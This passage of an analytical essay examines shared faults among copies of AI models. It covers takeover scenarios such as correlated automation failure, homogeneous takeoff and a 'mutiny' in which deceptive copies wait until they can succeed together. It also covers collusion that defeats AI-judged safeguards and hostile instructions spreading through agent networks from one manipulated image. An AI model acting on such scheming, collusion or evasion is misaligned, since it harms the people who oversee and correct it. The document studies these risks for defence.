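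Models varied widely in how well their copies could differ when they were supposed to. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B still matched 93% of the time, while two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time. Reasoning models were better than other models at differing and about as good at matching. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

An organisation can avoid much of the problem by numbering its copies and giving each one a different room to search, so that they don't have to guess what the others will do. This works when people already know how to divide the problem, but it doesn't help if every copy overlooks the same room while drawing up the list. The experiment also measured agreement on questions with many acceptable answers, so matching answers there aren't shared errors.

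### Shared faults as a danger

Copies that make the same choices without communicating are useful when people want them to cooperate, but they could also act together against people. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how many automated systems might fail at once. In this scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because being useful helps them gain influence. As businesses, governments and armies automate, society reaches a point where it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to keep behaving well.

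Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a local shock causes a few systems to misbehave, and the damage pushes other systems into conditions their training didn't cover, so more of them fail. If people have been good at stopping small failures, there may have been no medium-sized ones to alert them.

In this scenario, systems from different developers could fail together even without shared weights, because they face the same incentives and the same shock. Hammond and colleagues add that training the most advanced models is so expensive that many agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones, and so share their failures, biases and security weaknesses. They also note that some companies had recently built competitive models more cheaply, which could make the population more varied.

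Some writers on AI safety go further and expect advanced AIs to be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. They call this a homogeneous takeoff, where takeoff is a period in which AI becomes much more capable. They argue that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, so whoever trains the first very capable model can run many copies. Other organisations will find it cheaper to license that model than to train their own. Competitors will probably imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first models to help build later ones, which may inherit the earlier models' goals.

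If that is right, people are unlikely to have well-behaved AIs on their side against misbehaving ones. They may also get little warning. A single deceptive AI might have to act early, before its developer replaces it with a model that has different goals, but copies that expect their replacement to share their goals can wait until they are likely to succeed together.

The main reply is that the AIs may be homogeneous in some respects but not in others. Two companies may use the same algorithm but fine-tune their models on different material, and a model's goals could depend on that material. Supporters answer that fine-tuning mostly directs a very general model to a particular task without changing its goals. A competitor might also copy the parts of a method that make a model capable but skimp on the parts that make it safe, so that aligned and misaligned AIs would exist at the same time.

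Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation either. People are very similar and still fight wars. Even identical copies can have opposing aims, for example if one negotiates for a buyer and the other for the seller. Supporters accept that such conflicts would remain but expect them to be milder than a conflict between people and a hostile AI.

The lack of warning is also debatable. If the population's ability to deceive people grows gradually, clumsy attempts should come before skilful ones. The counter-argument is that the AIs may act like a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew's anger may build slowly, but the captain sees no failed mutinies because the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. For this to happen with AIs, they would have to be able to hide a plan and judge its chances of success before they were able to carry it out.

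Real copies have not so far been unanimous or patient. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, some agents refused to take part, and people discovered the attack within days. The coordination experiment also suggests that copies don't always agree. If two copies give the same answer 72% of the time, the most common answer accounts for between 72% and 85% of the copies, on average. At that rate, a plan that needs every copy to act alike without communicating would fail, but one that needs only a large majority could still work.

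Shared faults change how risk is distributed, even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose a method for aligning a model has a 10% chance of failing. If 1,000 organisations each train their own model and the failures are independent, about 100 of the models will be misaligned. If they all run copies of one model, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are misaligned and a 90% chance that none are, so the expected number is still 100. If one misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, the separate models are far worse, because at least one of them is almost certain to be misaligned. If a catastrophe requires most of the AIs to take part, the copies are worse.

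### Shared faults as a weakness of hostile AI

Copies in a hostile population would also share blind spots, which would give people some protection. Defenders with access to the weights could study one copy as often as they liked without alerting the rest, then use what they learned against all of them. Attackers use the same method against deployed models. Hardly any published work makes this general argument for defense, although several of its premises have support.

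A weakness shared by copies of a model can let an attack spread through a whole population. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues that simulated networks of up to a million agents that could read images. A single manipulated image made one agent follow hostile instructions and pass them on during ordinary exchanges with others. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if each compromised agent compromised one more at every step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. Hammond and colleagues rightly present this as a danger, because a third party could use the same method to make well-behaved agents follow hostile instructions.

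A hostile population would also have trouble checking its plans. Bowkis and colleagues worry that copies will approve each other's mistakes in work that nobody can test safely. A plan to take control from people would be such work, because the AIs could not rehearse all of it. The example of the 100-step project, in which the reviewer shares the author's mistakes, applies to them as much as to a company's researchers. Anyone who expects copies to do poorly at long research projects that can't be tested should also expect them to do poorly at a long conspiracy, which they couldn't test either.

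However, some harmful activities give immediate feedback. An agent trying to break into a computer can tell whether it has succeeded, and extra copies can make more attempts. The protection is therefore weakest against attacks that a population can divide into small, testable steps.

Shared weaknesses may also be less useful to defenders than they seem. Defenders would have to find a weakness before they needed to use it, and copies with different prompts and tools may not all respond to the same trick. A population that learned of its weakness could also avoid situations that expose it. But retraining didn't protect the Go programs from new versions of a known attack, so knowing about a weakness doesn't always remove it.

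### Safeguards that fail together

Developers combine several safeguards against misaligned AI, hoping that one will work where another fails, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this is a form of redundancy, so it depends on the safeguards failing independently, just as a vote depends on the voters making independent errors.

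Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time can be much better or much worse than one that fails 1% of the time, depending on how correlated their failures are. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times worse than the single safeguard. Even if one cause defeats all ten in only 1% of cases and their other failures are independent, the ten together are no better than the single one.

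Dung and Mai ask which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. The conditions are developers who won't make sacrifices for safety, extreme or sudden advances in capability, models that learn early to feign good behaviour, AIs that collude, narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour, tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to do, and good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations.

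| Technique | Basic idea | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
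| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and training passes on the combined skill | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest to use, but five conditions could make all three fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only condition that could clearly make both fail is good behaviour that doesn't carry over, which is also a problem for every other technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering. In general, they would favour a somewhat less reliable technique that fails under different conditions, much as a weaker model can improve a vote if it gets different questions wrong.

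Three of the techniques are prone to collusion because one AI trains, judges or argues against another. If the AIs are copies, they may also miss the same errors without colluding. Collusion and shared blind spots would look similar from outside, since in both cases the judge approves work that it should reject.

These ratings come from the researchers' reasoning, which they call exploratory, and no experiment has tested them. Some are also inconsistent. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the summary table marks it as safe from both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses. The counts also give every condition the same weight, regardless of how likely or serious it is.

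### Observations that could settle the disagreements

The value of a large workforce of copies depends on how many of their errors remain after review when no test is available. Researchers could give long projects to groups of copies, groups of different models and groups of people, built around questions whose answers an evaluator knows but hasn't published. They could then count the errors in each group's final report. If the copies' reports contain many more errors than those of equally able mixed groups, the number of copies overstates what they can do on such projects. If the difference is small, the optimists have a good case even for work that has no clear test.

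Repairing shared errors depends on making copies differ without making them less accurate. To test whether fine-tuning can do this, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model for different roles and measure their error correlation on the same questions before and after, while keeping accuracy equal. A large drop in correlation would suggest that it can. If the correlation barely changes, organisations will need outside checks or other models.

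Whether all the copies in a population would share the same goals depends partly on how much fine-tuning changes those goals. To test this, researchers could train a model to have a hidden harmful goal, let separate teams fine-tune it for ordinary jobs, and count how many of the resulting models keep the goal. A habit of overusing the word "goblin" persisted into later OpenAI models, but overusing a word is very different from having a goal.

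The dispute about warnings will be easier to judge as incidents accumulate. A series of clumsy deceptions, each slightly more skilful than the last, would be evidence against the comparison with a mutiny. An absence of incidents would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the AIs are safe or that unsafe ones are waiting to act.

The number of misaligned copies needed to cause a catastrophe depends on people's defences as well as on the AIs. Security teams could test this with exercises in which one copy, then ten, then a hundred attempt a harmful task in a simulated company. If a single copy can do serious damage, variety among AIs offers little safety, since one bad model would be enough. If serious damage takes a large group, a population with a shared fault is the greater concern.

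Researchers could also test whether shared weaknesses would help defend against hostile AI. They could find a weakness in one copy, try it on copies with other prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and then tell the copies about it and try again. If the weakness persists through all of this, defenders could prepare a response that works against a whole population. If a warning in the prompt is enough to remove it, a hostile population could protect itself once one copy noticed the weakness and warned the others.
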